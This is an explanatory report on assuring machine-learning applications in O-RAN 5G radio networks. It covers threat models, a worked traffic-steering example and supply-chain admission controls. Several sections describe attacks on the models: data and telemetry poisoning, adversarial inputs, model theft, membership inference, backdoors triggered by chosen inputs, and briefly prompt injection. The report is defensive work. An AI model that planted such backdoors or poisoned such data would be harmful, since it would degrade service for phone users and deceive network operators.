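# Security assurance for AI components in 5G radio access networks

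## AI models in a 5G radio network and what it means to assure them

Security assurance for AI components in a mobile network means showing, with evidence, that an attacker cannot easily tamper with, mislead or misuse the machine-learning models that help run the network, and that service stays acceptable if one succeeds. The models control parts of the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and their software that connect phones to the operator's core network. One model may choose which cell serves a phone, and another may put a lightly used transmitter to sleep at night. Operators used to get such software from the base station's manufacturer. They can now also install it from companies that built none of the equipment, but they must then judge for themselves whether to trust it with live calls.

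### The parts of the network

A cell is the area that one set of antennas covers, and a base station usually runs several cells. When a phone moves away or its cell fills up, the network passes the connection to a neighbouring cell, a step called a handover. The base station decides at least a thousand times a second which phones may use which frequencies.

For decades, one manufacturer supplied all of this as a closed product. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela et al., 2026) describes how proprietary hardware, software and cabling protocols tied an operator to its supplier. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu et al., 2026) points out that such base stations already optimized themselves. The operator set performance targets and algorithms in the manufacturer's software computed how to meet them, but the operator could not choose the algorithm. In 2018, AT&T, China Mobile,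 Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange formed the O-RAN ALLIANCE to change that. Its architecture, O-RAN, divides the base station into units with open interfaces between them and adds platforms, called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), that can run outside software.

| Part | Job | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| O-RU (radio unit) | Sends and receives the radio signal | Continuous |
| O-DU (distributed unit) | Schedules which phone uses which frequencies; does the upper part of the signal processing | Every time slot, one millisecond or less |
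| O-CU (central unit) | Manages each phone's connection, including handovers; links the RAN to the core network | As events occur |
| Near-real-time RIC | Hosts xApps, applications that read recent measurements and send control commands | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Non-real-time RIC | Hosts rApps, applications that study trends across many cells, set policy and manage models | Over 1 s |
| SMO (service management and orchestration) | Installs, configures and supervises the other parts; contains the non-real-time RIC | No fixed deadline |

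This layout is largely due to timing deadlines. A time slot can end before a message can travel to an outside controller and back, so scheduling stays in the O-DU. Researchers have proposed another type of application, the dApp, which would run inside the base station and act in under 10 ms. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group is still studying it.

### One turn of the control loop

Traffic steering, which spreads phones over cells so that none fills up, shows how the parts work together. When a base station first connects to the near-real-time RIC over the E2 interface, it lists the measurements it can report and the commands it accepts. *xDevSM* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for writing xApps, describes this exchange. The traffic-steering xApp then subscribes to the measurements it needs.

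1. The phone measures the signal from its own cell and from neighbouring cells, and sends the readings to the base station.
2. The base station adds figures that it counts itself, such as how much data it has delivered to the phone, and sends the whole over E2 as a key performance measurement (KPM) report.
3. The RIC delivers the report to the xApp. It also has a shared database from which other xApps can read network data.
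4. The xApp feeds the report to its model, which scores the cells that could serve the phone. A policy from the non-real-time RIC, which arrives over a separate interface named A1, may narrow the choice, for example by capping the load on one cell.
5. If another cell scores better, the xApp sends a command back over E2. The O-CU carries out the handover, and the next report shows the result.

A KPM report therefore mixes values the phone supplied with values the base station counted. A malicious phone can falsify the values it supplies but has much less influence over the base station's counts, and several safeguards depend on that difference.

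The model can run outside the xApp. In *ONDT* (2026), which describes an emulated O-RAN network for experiments, the rApp runs the model and produces a policy, and the xApp only translates that policy into commands. An operator who examines only the xApp in such a design has not examined the model. The command set also varies. *AI-Native Open RAN* (Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an xApp can observe and change only what the base station exposes over E2, so the base station's software limits what a bad xApp can do.

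Small models fit the time budget easily. Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, compiled two simple classifiers into an xApp on a testbed. One calculation took 1 to 5 microseconds with logistic regression and 10 to 25 microseconds with a small neural network, and the end-to-end service time stayed below 4 ms. They used synthetic data, so the test gives little evidence of how well such a model would decide in a real network. Some xApps also have much more time than the 10 ms limit. The control process in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which divides radio capacity among groups of users, runs at a nominal one decision per second, which leaves time to check a decision before it takes effect.

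### Three settings for learned models

xApps and rApps are one of three places in which learned models run, and the evidence an operator can get differs a good deal between them.

The air interface is the radio link between phone and base station. A model can improve channel feedback, the phone's description of how the radio path distorts the signal, by predicting how the path will change or by compressing the description. It can help with beam management by measuring a few of the narrow beams that a base station can form and predicting which of the others would serve a phone best. It can also estimate the phone's position from the pattern of arriving signals. The standards body for mobile networks, 3GPP, studied all three uses in Release 18 of its specifications. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) reports that the results for beams and positioning were convincing,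 while those for channel prediction lacked thorough comparison with conventional methods, and 3GPP extended that study before specifying channel prediction. According to *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026), 3GPP adopted binding specifications for channel prediction, beam prediction and positioning in Release 19. It left compression, which needs a model in the phone to encode and another in the base station to decode, until Release 20. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) names joint training of these models between vendors as a problem that 3GPP still had to address.

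Assurance is harder in this setting because the model may run on equipment the operator cannot access. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) lists the phone, the RAN node and two core network functions as places where a positioning model could run. An operator cannot inspect the software in every customer's phone.

RAN management functions can also use AI models. 3GPP has standardized support for models that save energy, balance load between cells and manage handovers. It specifies the information that network nodes exchange for these purposes and leaves the algorithm to the manufacturer. It has also specified how operators manage a model over its life. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) warns against confusing these slow management functions with the fast monitoring that air-interface models need.

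xApps and rApps often do the same jobs as the management functions. The difference lies in who picks the algorithm. An operator can install, update or replace a RIC application without touching the base station's software, provided that the base station exposes the right measurements and commands. With that freedom comes work that a single supplier would otherwise have done. When the model, its host and the radio node come from different companies, Chih-Lin I and colleagues note, the operator has to verify the environment in which the model runs and establish which version is active after an update or a rollback.

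An operator that buys everything from one vendor can still end up with learned models in its network. Ericsson, a large manufacturer of base stations, announced a subscription in June 2026 that puts models directly into its baseband units and radios (*The RAN gets smarter*, 2026). One of them performs link adaptation, which means choosing a data rate to suit current radio conditions. In that case, the manufacturer holds the code, the training data and most of the test results, and the operator sees only what the manufacturer chooses to share.

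### What operators run in 2026

Models from the big vendors are the furthest along in deployment. Ericsson says its network-optimization software makes more than 100 million inferences a day across 11 million cells (TechAfrica News, 2026). That is roughly nine inferences per cell per day, which is enough for slow tuning of settings but far too few for steering individual phones.

Faster models inside the base station are moving from trial to service, but it is unclear how many are in service. Ericsson's first features went on sale in the second quarter of 2026. *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) put the number of customers at around 15, including both live deployments and trials. The Japanese operator SoftBank tested the link-adaptation model with Ericsson on its commercial 5G network (SoftBank, 2026). Peak gains were about 25 percent in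 spectral efficiency (the traffic carried in a given amount of spectrum) and 50 percent in download speed; the average for both was about 10 percent. The two companies also evaluated robustness and stability but published no figures for either. According to *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026), the Australian operator Optus has also reported gains on its live network, while SK Telecom cautions that such features remain hard to scale across equipment from several vendors. Orange was still preparing a live test of Nokia's platform in September (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*).

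Third-party software has a shorter record. AT&T (2025) announced that in July 2025 it became the first operator to let a third-party rApp optimize its live network, after extensive testing. xApps, which act faster and on individual phones, are further behind. In November 2026, Chih-Lin I and colleagues described RICs as hosting both xApps and rApps "in operator labs and research testbeds". Much of the AI that operators already use does other work. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments!* (2026) lists configuration, anomaly detection and finding the root causes of faults, and includes trust among the problems still to solve. An operator that runs a third-party xApp in a live network today therefore has few precedents to follow.

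### A traffic-steering xApp for 1,000 phones

Suppose an operator faces that decision. A software company offers it a traffic-steering xApp that contains a trained model. The operator did not write the code or train the model. The xApp would run on the operator's near-real-time RIC and serve 1,000 phones spread over a group of neighbouring cells. The base stations send one KPM report per phone per second, and the xApp can send back commands that move a phone from one cell to another. It cannot do anything else, such as switch off a cell, change transmission power or read the content of a customer's traffic. The O-CU carries out each handover, and the O-DU goes on scheduling as before.

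Even in this modest case, the xApp receives 1,000 reports a second, or 86.4 million a day. If its model runs once per report, this one xApp makes nearly as many inferences as Ericsson counts across its 11 million cells. At that rate, a mistake that the model makes once in a million reports would occur about 86 times a day.

A single mistake usually does little harm. The phone lands in a weaker cell and its data slows until a later command moves it back. But if the xApp sends several hundred phones to the same cell within a few seconds, the cell fills up and calls drop, possibly including an emergency call. If it moves phones back and forth between two cells, each handover briefly interrupts the connection and adds signalling. The operator has to decide what it must know before accepting these risks in exchange for better load balancing.

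### Claim, argument and evidence

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that stated security claims hold for a system in its real setting. It differs from security itself because an xApp can be secure even if nobody can show that it is. Engineers usually structure an assurance case in three layers. A claim states what holds and under which conditions, an argument explains why the claim follows, and evidence supports each step of the argument.

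A hypothetical claim about the xApp is that it cannot move more than 50 phones in any one minute, whatever the KPM reports contain. The argument might be that every command passes through a limiter outside the xApp, that the limiter blocks any command that would exceed the 50-phone limit, and that nothing in a report can alter the limiter's count. The evidence would include a configuration record showing that the xApp has no other route to the base stations, a test in which engineers feed the xApp hostile reports and count the handovers, and proof that the limiter in service is the one they tested.

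Setting out the case like this gives a sceptic specific points to challenge. The case may have missed a second route, or the test may have lasted only ten minutes at a quiet hour. A reviewer may also accept every step and still find the claim too weak, because 50 badly chosen moves could overfill a small cell. The claim "The xApp is secure" gives a sceptic nothing so specific to challenge, and no finite set of tests could establish it. A certificate can also serve as evidence, but only for what the certifier examined.

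Assurance evidence also goes out of date. Analysys Mason's *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (2026), a study commissioned by Ericsson and based on a survey of 50 large operators, predicts that suppliers will deliver most rApps as online subscriptions because AI models need frequent updates. The same reasoning would apply to xApps. Each new version of a model may behave differently from the one the operator tested, so someone has to decide which tests to repeat.

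Assuring a model involves two aims that are easily confused. Protecting a model means keeping attackers from altering it, stealing it or feeding it inputs that make it decide wrongly. Containing it means keeping the network working acceptably when the model decides wrongly for any reason. Suppose the supplier trained the traffic-steering model on ordinary weekdays, and a concert then brings most of the 1,000 phones into one corner of the area, where the model sends them all to the same cell. Every protective check passes because no attacker took part, the software is the approved version, and every report was true. Only a mechanism that restrains the model's commands or hands control to a simpler fallback program would help.

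Containment also has gaps. A limit on handovers does not stop a malicious xApp from copying the measurements of 1,000 phones, which may show roughly where their owners are, and sending them to an outsider. The operator therefore needs separate claims and evidence for protection and containment. For protection, it has to ask what an attacker can reach and change, while for containment it can assume the worst possible model output and work out what would happen to the phones.

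## Defining the assets, attackers and threats

To make security claims about a model that a test could disprove, the operator has to specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker can reach and how much damage is acceptable. For the traffic-steering xApp, the operator starts by listing what needs protection.

### What needs protection

Training data are the records of past traffic that the supplier used to build the model. Anyone who alters them changes what the model learns, and anyone who reads them may find out where people were. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and the code that applies them. Live telemetry means the KPM reports, including the copies in the RIC's shared database. Control commands are the messages that move phones between cells. Subscriber data include each phone's measurements and the identifier the RIC uses for it.

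An attacker who wants to use the xApp to disrupt calls has to influence its commands, and the other assets matter to this attacker only as ways to do that. Reading the measurements is enough to track a politician around the city.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists 40 types of data that need protection, and marks what kind each needs and whether it applies in storage or in transit. Messages on the E2 link, for example, need protection against eavesdropping, alteration, forgery and replay. The document marks the trained model for protection in storage only. This leaves a gap for an operator who buys a model from an outside supplier, because the model is in transit during delivery.

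### What each attacker can reach

The same document sorts attackers by who they are: cyber-criminals, insiders, hacktivists, cyber-terrorists, low-skilled "script kiddies" and nation states. This helps judge how likely an attack is, but a tester needs to know the attacker's position in the network, because a criminal and a spy who control the same phone can send the same reports.

| Position | Can read | Can change |
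|---|---|---|
| Phone | Its own measurements and the commands it receives | The values it reports; its real location, data use and radio conditions |
| Base-station unit | Data about the phones in its cells | Its own counts, the phone readings it forwards, and whether it obeys a command |
| Interface, such as the E2 link | Size and timing of messages; their content if encryption is missing | Whether messages arrive; their content if encryption is missing |
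| Application on the RIC | Whatever its permissions allow, possibly the whole shared database | Database entries it may write; commands it may send |
| Supplier | Training data, the model, and any data the operator sends back | Code, model, libraries and every update |
| Insider at the operator | Whatever the person's account opens | Settings, permissions and software versions |

The phone is the easiest position for an attacker to obtain, since anyone can buy one and stand near a base station. *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of O-RAN data, describes the possibility of a botnet, a large group of hijacked phones that an attacker can direct together. The survey distinguishes this from false reports that enter through a compromised base station or a forged E2 connection.

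Operators used to trust their base stations because they owned them. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rogue Cell* that this reason for trust no longer holds where companies share a network, as Vodafone and Orange do in parts of Spain. If the companies earn money according to how many phones their cells serve, each has a reason to make its own cells look better than they are. In a network with a single owner, an attacker would first have to break into a base station.

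The main danger on the links is an attacker who sits between two parts of the network. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an attacker could insert false measurements on the way to the RIC or harmful commands on the way to the base station. For the E2 link, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) specifies IPsec, a standard method of encrypting and authenticating network traffic, but this does not stop a legitimate sender from sending false data. When Groen and colleagues added IPsec to a test network, it increased the processing delay by at most 50 microseconds per packet, compared with a limit of 10 ms, but encryption took a lot of processor time at high data rates.

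*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) considers a malicious xApp the most plausible threat to traffic steering, because it costs much less than jammers or fake base stations. The paper assumes that the xApp can read and write the shared database and send commands over E2. This was reasonable in 2024, when the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security study had found that the databases lacked authentication or authorization. A later version of the security requirements added rules on access to sensitive data in the near-real-time RIC and its xApps, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*. An operator still has to check whether its RIC follows these rules.

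The steering xApp could be the victim of such a program or the malicious program itself. Its permissions may not limit the damage if the RIC itself has flaws. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) maps known threats and published attacks in a database. One of these attacks exploits the RIC to divert customers' traffic to a route where it disappears, which the steering xApp has no permission to do.

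Insiders are also a threat. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reports that successful attacks on telecom companies by malicious insiders working for nation states increased in 2024. Its security group has assumed since 2020 that an attacker is always present in the network, which is the starting point of zero trust.

### How the O-RAN ALLIANCE built its list of AI threats

The security group, Working Group 11, started from two general lists of attacks on machine learning, rather than from attacks on mobile networks, and applied them to O-RAN. One was the 2023 top ten from OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. The other was a 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The group drew ten classes of attack from them, including data poisoning, model stealing and supply-chain attacks. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, this work added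 39 AI threats in 2024 to a threat model that then covered more than 160 threats to all parts of O-RAN, but the version that the group completed that December has 37 numbered entries in its AI section.

The group then classified the AI threats with STRIDE, a scheme from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six types of threat. Applied to the steering xApp, they are:

- Spoofing: another program poses as the xApp.
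- Tampering: someone alters a report or the model.
- Repudiation: someone sends a command and can later deny it.
- Information disclosure: someone reads phones' measurements without permission.
- Denial of service: someone floods the RIC so that commands arrive too late.
- Elevation of privilege: the xApp gains rights that the operator never gave it.

The entries in the AI section cover only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The other threat types still apply to an xApp, but the document lists them with the threats to the RIC and its applications.

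Finally, the O-RAN ALLIANCE rated each threat by severity and likelihood. These ratings give an operator little help in setting priorities, because all 37 entries are rated high in severity and only the estimated likelihood separates the 17 high risks from the 20 medium ones. Some entries also overlap. Four of them cover misleading a trained model with altered inputs, but three are rated as medium risks and one as high. One of the four uses self-driving cars and healthcare as its examples, which suggests how general the source material was.

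An operator can therefore use the list to check that it has not forgotten a type of attack, but it has to do its own rating for each application. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025) offers a method and a tool for doing this for one O-RAN use case at a time. Rating by use case also matters because the most common harm is loss of service, and how bad that is depends on which commands an application can send. According to *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, about 60 percent of the risks found in O-RAN as of 2024 concerned denial of service and performance.

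The group has since revised the document several times. Version 7.00 mostly concerned the SMO and the cloud platform. Version 8.00, from February 2026, added threats in which an attacker misleads a finished model, and identified the weaknesses that existing AI threats exploit (the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*). A companion study on AI added threats from a model's dependencies and from the removal of watermarks, hidden marks that show who owns a model. Version 9.00, from July 2026, corrected which assets some AI threats affect and began to record residual risk (the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026*, 2026). The organization announced 66 more new or updated documents in October (the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Statements and Announcements*), so an operator should check for a newer version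 before relying on this one.

### The main attacks on a learned model

Writers on O-RAN use "data poisoning" for two attacks. In the usual sense, the attacker falsifies the data on which a model trains. For example, if someone adds records in which one cell always gave excellent service, the steering model learns to steer users to that cell and continues to do so after the attacker has left. In the other sense, the attacker falsifies the telemetry that a trained model reads. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (2025) calls this "KPM poisoning". The false reports affect the xApp's decisions only while they continue, unless the supplier later trains a new model on them.

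An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a trained model produce a wrong output. It may differ very little from a genuine input. A false KPM report is adversarial if the attacker picked its values for their effect on the model. For example, the values might make the model forecast good service from a cell that is already full, so phones move there and their data slows.

Model theft means copying the model's file, or rebuilding the model by observing which outputs follow from which inputs. The supplier loses its investment. For the operator, the greater danger is that a thief can use the copy to prepare other attacks in private. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) notes that an attacker can design attacks against even an approximate copy and then transfer them to the real model.

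With membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Dayaratne and colleagues explain that in traffic steering this could reveal, for example, whether a certain phone had connected to a certain cell. They describe how a malicious xApp might do this by searching the shared database for leftover training data, or by altering one phone's records and observing how the forecasts change. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often either method would succeed.

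In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker changes the training data, a library, the model or an update before the software reaches the operator, possibly without the supplier noticing. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain input, called the trigger. Groen and colleagues give the example of an xApp that treats some users unfairly whenever the trigger appears. A steering xApp with a backdoor could work well for months and then send every phone to one cell. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor, because they would reveal it only if they happened to include the trigger.

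Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads. The December 2024 AI section does not list this threat. The steering xApp is not exposed because it reads only numbers, but an operator that lets a language model write or adjust its xApps should include prompt injection in its own analysis.

### Measured attacks on xApps

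Early experiments mostly concerned xApps that classify interference. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) describes a malicious xApp that ran on the same RIC as an xApp that distinguishes normal signals from jamming, and shared a database with it. The malicious xApp altered database entries before the classifier read them, to make it mistake a jammed signal for a normal one. Sapavath and colleagues, whose work Aizikovich and colleagues review, ran similar attacks on a testbed and found that even very small changes to the input badly reduced the classifier's accuracy. The network's capacity fell, and it lost more of the transmitted bits.

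The attack in *Rogue Cell* is the closest match to the running example. Aizikovich and colleagues connected a simulated radio network with moving phones to the O-RAN Software Community's open-source near-real-time RIC software. Four xApps handled the steering. The first collected measurements, the second picked out phones with unusual service, the third forecast the quality each of those phones would get from neighbouring cells, and the fourth decided whether to move the phone. The researchers compared a normal run with one in which a single cell reported false figures for its own performance. They had trained a substitute for the forecasting model and used it to choose figures that would produce a high forecast.

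On average, the malicious cell received 248.5 percent more phones than it normally would have, or about three and a half times as many. If ten cells shared the 1,000 phones of the running example equally, the same increase would put almost 350 phones in one cell instead of 100. This is only an illustration, because the result depends on the cell layout and the model. The experiment also used a fairly simple statistical forecaster and measured where the phones went, not how many calls dropped. But it does show that one malicious cell can take over much of the steering without tampering with the xApp, the RIC or any other cell.

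Another set of experiments measured how much attacks on a traffic-steering model reduced coverage. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. Aizikovich and colleagues report that, in the worst cases, calculated changes to the phones' measurements reduced the coverage rate by 50 percent and jamming reduced it by 25 percent.

An operator should not count a model's secrecy or the speed of the near-real-time control loop as a defence against false inputs. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes an attack that does not require access to the model's inner workings. It uses perturbations prepared in advance to work on many different inputs, so the attacker does not need to calculate one for each input. The researchers tested the attack over the air on an interference-classification xApp, which they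 built in two versions with different types of input, and on an emulator for a power-saving rApp.

All of these experiments took place in simulators, emulators or testbeds. They show that the attacks work under the researchers' conditions, but provide little evidence of how often anyone would try them on a commercial network.

### When every report is true

Most of these attacks falsify a number between the measurement and the model. An attacker can also change the actual conditions being measured. Suppose someone controls a few dozen phones in one cell and has them all start large downloads. The cell fills up, the phones and the base station report this correctly, and the xApp moves other customers to neighbouring cells. When the downloads stop, it moves them back. By repeating this, the attacker can cause repeated needless handovers for customers whose phones the attacker does not control.

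Every cryptographic check passes, because the phones have valid subscriptions, nobody has altered the reports on the way, and the xApp is the version that the operator approved. Comparing a phone's report with the count from the base station's O-DU exposes only false reports, such as Groen and colleagues' example of a phone that reports low throughput while it is receiving data quickly. If the owner has shielded the phone so that its throughput really is low, the two figures agree. Attackers can therefore influence what a trusted channel measures, even if they cannot forge its data.

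The jamming result above comes closest to measuring this problem, since a jammer changes what phones actually observe. The evidence is imperfect because jamming also harms the radio link directly, so some of the lost coverage would have occurred under any steering method, including one without a learned model.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat list has no obvious place for an attacker who deliberately causes a condition that is then accurately measured and reported to an AI model. None of the list's 37 AI entries explicitly describes this attack. The list includes jamming among the threats to the radio network, but the concern there is lost signals. STRIDE makes the attack easy to overlook because it defines tampering as the malicious modification of data, and this attacker does not modify any data.

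To cause a real condition, the attacker needs phones or a transmitter in the right place, and each device affects only the cells around it, whereas a malicious xApp can reach all 1,000 phones at once. But the operator cannot forbid the behaviour, because customers also download large files and walk into basements, so it can only limit how far the xApp reacts. This limit also works equally well when the cause is innocent, such as a crowd at a concert.

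### Claims for the traffic-steering xApp

The operator can now specify an attacker, a limit and the harm it will tolerate in each claim. The numbers below are hypothetical, and a real operator would choose its own to suit its cells.

| Attacker | Claim | Harm the operator tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who controls up to 20 of the 1,000 phones and can make them report anything, true or false | The attack causes the xApp to move no more than 10 other phones in any one minute | Brief interruptions and slower data for those 10; any service at all for the attacker's own phones |
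| One base-station unit that falsifies its reports | Its cell gains no more than 20 percent more phones than it would with honest reports | Slower data in that cell |
| The xApp itself, whether the supplier made it malicious or someone took it over | It moves no more than 50 phones in any one minute, and none into a cell that is over 80 percent full | Poorly chosen cells for up to 50 phones a minute |
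| The same xApp, trying to collect subscriber data | It reads measurements only from the 1,000 phones it serves and sends none of them out of the RIC | The supplier receives totals for the whole area that the operator has approved |
| One employee with administrator rights | The employee cannot change the xApp, its limits or its permissions without a second person's approval | The employee can switch the xApp off, which leaves handovers to the base stations' own rules |

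Engineers can test the first claim by running the same traffic with and without the 20 hostile phones and comparing the number of handovers. The words "true or false" are needed because a test that used only forged reports would miss an attacker who causes real congestion. The steering system in *Rogue Cell* would have failed the second claim, with a gain of 248.5 percent against a limit of 20 percent. The third claim adds a cap on cell load to the earlier limit of 50 moves a minute.

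All the claims about handovers assume that the encryption on the E2 link works. An attacker who could forge a command on that link would bypass the limiter, and the resulting handover would not be counted. The operator needs separate evidence for that assumption, such as a test showing that the base station refuses an unencrypted connection.

The claims also assume that attackers do not cooperate. The 80 percent rule depends on a load figure reported by the cell itself. If a cell falsely reported that it was half empty, a malicious xApp could fill it completely, 50 phones at a time, without the limiter detecting a problem. Before admitting the xApp, the operator has to decide whether that combination is likely enough to need its own claim.

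## Admitting and confining a model or application

The claims about the traffic-steering xApp hold only if the RIC runs the same software the operator examined and that software can reach only what the operator has allowed. Admission covers the software's identity, from the supplier's build until the operator removes it. Confinement covers what the software can connect to, read and change while it runs.

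ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) covers most of the admission steps for both xApps and rApps. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, took the text from version 9 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's requirements. Those requirements had reached version 15 by July 2026, so an operator should name the newer version in its contracts. Chiu's *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (2026) matches each supply-chain threat with a control and with a record that an operator can check.

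### From the supplier's build to removal

The table follows one package through its life and draws on both documents.

| Step | Evidence the operator keeps | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Signed record of the build system and source code; build logs | The builder or source is not the approved one |
| Vendor signature | Signature, certificate and a hash of each file | A hash does not match, or the certificate comes from an unknown authority |
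| Software bill of materials | The signed list; a comparison with approved components | An unexpected or outdated component |
| Vulnerability scan | Dated scan report; the supplier's answer to each finding | A known flaw without a fix or an explanation |
| Signature check by the SMO | Log entry for each package and file | The SMO rejects the package |
| Onboarding | The operator's own signature; approvals; a snapshot of permissions | Permissions exceed the approved list, or an approval is missing |
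| Update | Change log, new signatures and component list, rollout log | A file changed without an entry in the change log |
| Rollback | Written authorization for one named older version | An older version runs without authorization |
| Removal | Final report; list of revoked certificates and tokens | An old certificate still opens a connection |

The operator cannot watch the supplier build a package from source code and trained parameters, but it can ask for provenance, a signed record of which system built the package and from what. Provenance exposes a package that an attacker built elsewhere, but not an attacker inside the approved build system. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers inserted malicious code before the build and the signing service then approved the result. The paper calls for reproducible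 builds, among other checks, so that someone else can repeat the build and compare the output. Reproducible builds suit code better than models, because training usually involves random choices, so a second run rarely produces identical parameters.

To sign the package, the supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The supplier may sign the whole package or a table with one hash per file. When the package arrives, the SMO recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against a root certificate. ETSI requires the root certificate to reach the operator separately, because an attacker could replace both if it came with the package.

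A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a package. In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a malicious library under the name of one of the supplier's internal libraries, and the build system fetches it instead. An SBOM can expose this by showing the operator a component from an unexpected source. ETSI's 2025 edition leaves its clause on SBOMs void, but the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 list of mandatory requirements includes a vendor-signed SBOM with every delivery. A contract that cites only the ETSI edition may therefore not entitle the operator to one.

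A vulnerability scan compares the components with public lists of known flaws. The ETSI edition requires the supplier to certify the package, the operator to test it for known vulnerabilities, and the supplier to fix any that the operator finds. A clean result soon goes out of date because researchers keep finding flaws in old components. ETSI says the operator's catalogue must contain no vulnerable packages, so the operator should rescan the packages in it. A vulnerability scan also cannot find a backdoor in the supplier's own code or in the model's parameters.

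After these checks, the operator adds its own signature, which covers both the package and the supplier's signature and binds the package to that operator. The cloud platform checks both signatures whenever it starts the xApp, so a genuine package made for another operator will not run. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, version 14 of the requirements, from February 2026, added a step in which the onboarding software checks that each package is authentic and unaltered.

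An insider can also do damage during onboarding without changing the package, by giving the xApp more permissions than were approved. Chiu recommends comparing the requested permissions with an approved profile and requiring approval for any change. If the profile or the record of a change's approval is missing, the operator should reject the xApp or send it for further review.

An update has to pass the same checks as a new package. Rollback is harder to regulate because the operator needs it when a new model performs badly, but an attacker can use it to restore a version with a known flaw. In ETSI's 2025 edition, the cloud platform "shall" prevent unauthorized rollback of its own software, but applications only "should" have protection against downgrades. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that version 15 strengthened the rules for both the platform and applications on unauthorized installation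 and on failed updates and rollbacks. The operator can reconcile the two needs by allowing rollback only to a short list of older versions that it still considers safe. For models, the operator also needs to review that list whenever the network changes, because an older model's training data won't include cells added later.

To remove the xApp, the operator has to revoke its certificates, tokens and identifiers and write a report of what it did. Deleting the package from the catalogue does not stop a copy that is already running, so the July 2026 onboarding specification adds a check that nobody is using the package before it is deleted. The operator should archive the software in case of a later investigation, but it has to securely erase sensitive data, including any phone measurements the xApp left behind.

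### What a signature on a model file proves

A valid signature on the steering model proves that someone with the supplier's private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. If the operator also records the file's hash during testing, it can show that the model it installs is the one it tested.

The signature does not prove that the key's rightful owner signed the model, because someone could have stolen the key. It also does not show how the model behaves. If someone poisoned the training data without the supplier's knowledge, the supplier would sign the resulting model, and it would pass every later signature check. The supplier could also sign a list of hashes of its training files, which would help an investigator establish later what the model was trained on, but the hashes would not show whether the records in those files were true.

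The O-RAN ALLIANCE's mandatory requirements for AI include sourcing and cleaning data securely and preventing data poisoning. Evidence of compliance has to come from the supplier's data-handling records and from tests of the finished model.

A signature also covers only the files the supplier signed. If the package contains just the program, and the program downloads its model after it starts, the supplier or an attacker can replace the model without triggering a check by the SMO. An xApp that keeps learning in service raises a similar problem, because its parameters move further from the signed ones as it trains. Chiu therefore argues that integrity and provenance checks should cover models and policy logic as well as program images. For the steering xApp, the operator can require that the package include the model as a signed file and that the xApp have no permission to overwrite it.

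### Grading the supplier's evidence

Chiu proposes four levels of evidence, which an operator could write into a tender or an admission policy.

| Level | Development practice | Components and known flaws | Build and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informal review | No SBOM | Unsigned or unverifiable files |
| 1 | Documented process, basic review | SBOM and basic scan | Signed files; fixed version labels |
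| 2 | Protected build and release systems | SBOM, list of approved components, monitoring | Controlled build with verifiable provenance |
| 3 | Separation of duties, hardened build machines | SBOM, plus statements on which known flaws affect the product or a documented process for exceptions | Hardened build platform, protection against rollback, optional public log |

An application's overall level is the lowest of its three grades, so a supplier cannot make up for a missing component list with a strong build system. For example, an application graded Level 3 for its build platform and Level 1 for its component list gets Level 1 overall.

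Chiu also outlines a program that would check the evidence automatically. It would confirm that the signer and builder are on the operator's list, that the components come from approved sources, and that the requested permissions do not exceed the approved ones. It would then accept the application, block it, or refer it to a person. For the example of a tampered update, Chiu recommends at least Level 2, because a signature alone may not reveal that an attacker has taken over the supplier's release system. Only Level 3 includes rollback protection, but the operator of the steering xApp could reasonably ask for it in addition to Level 2, because the xApp controls live handovers.

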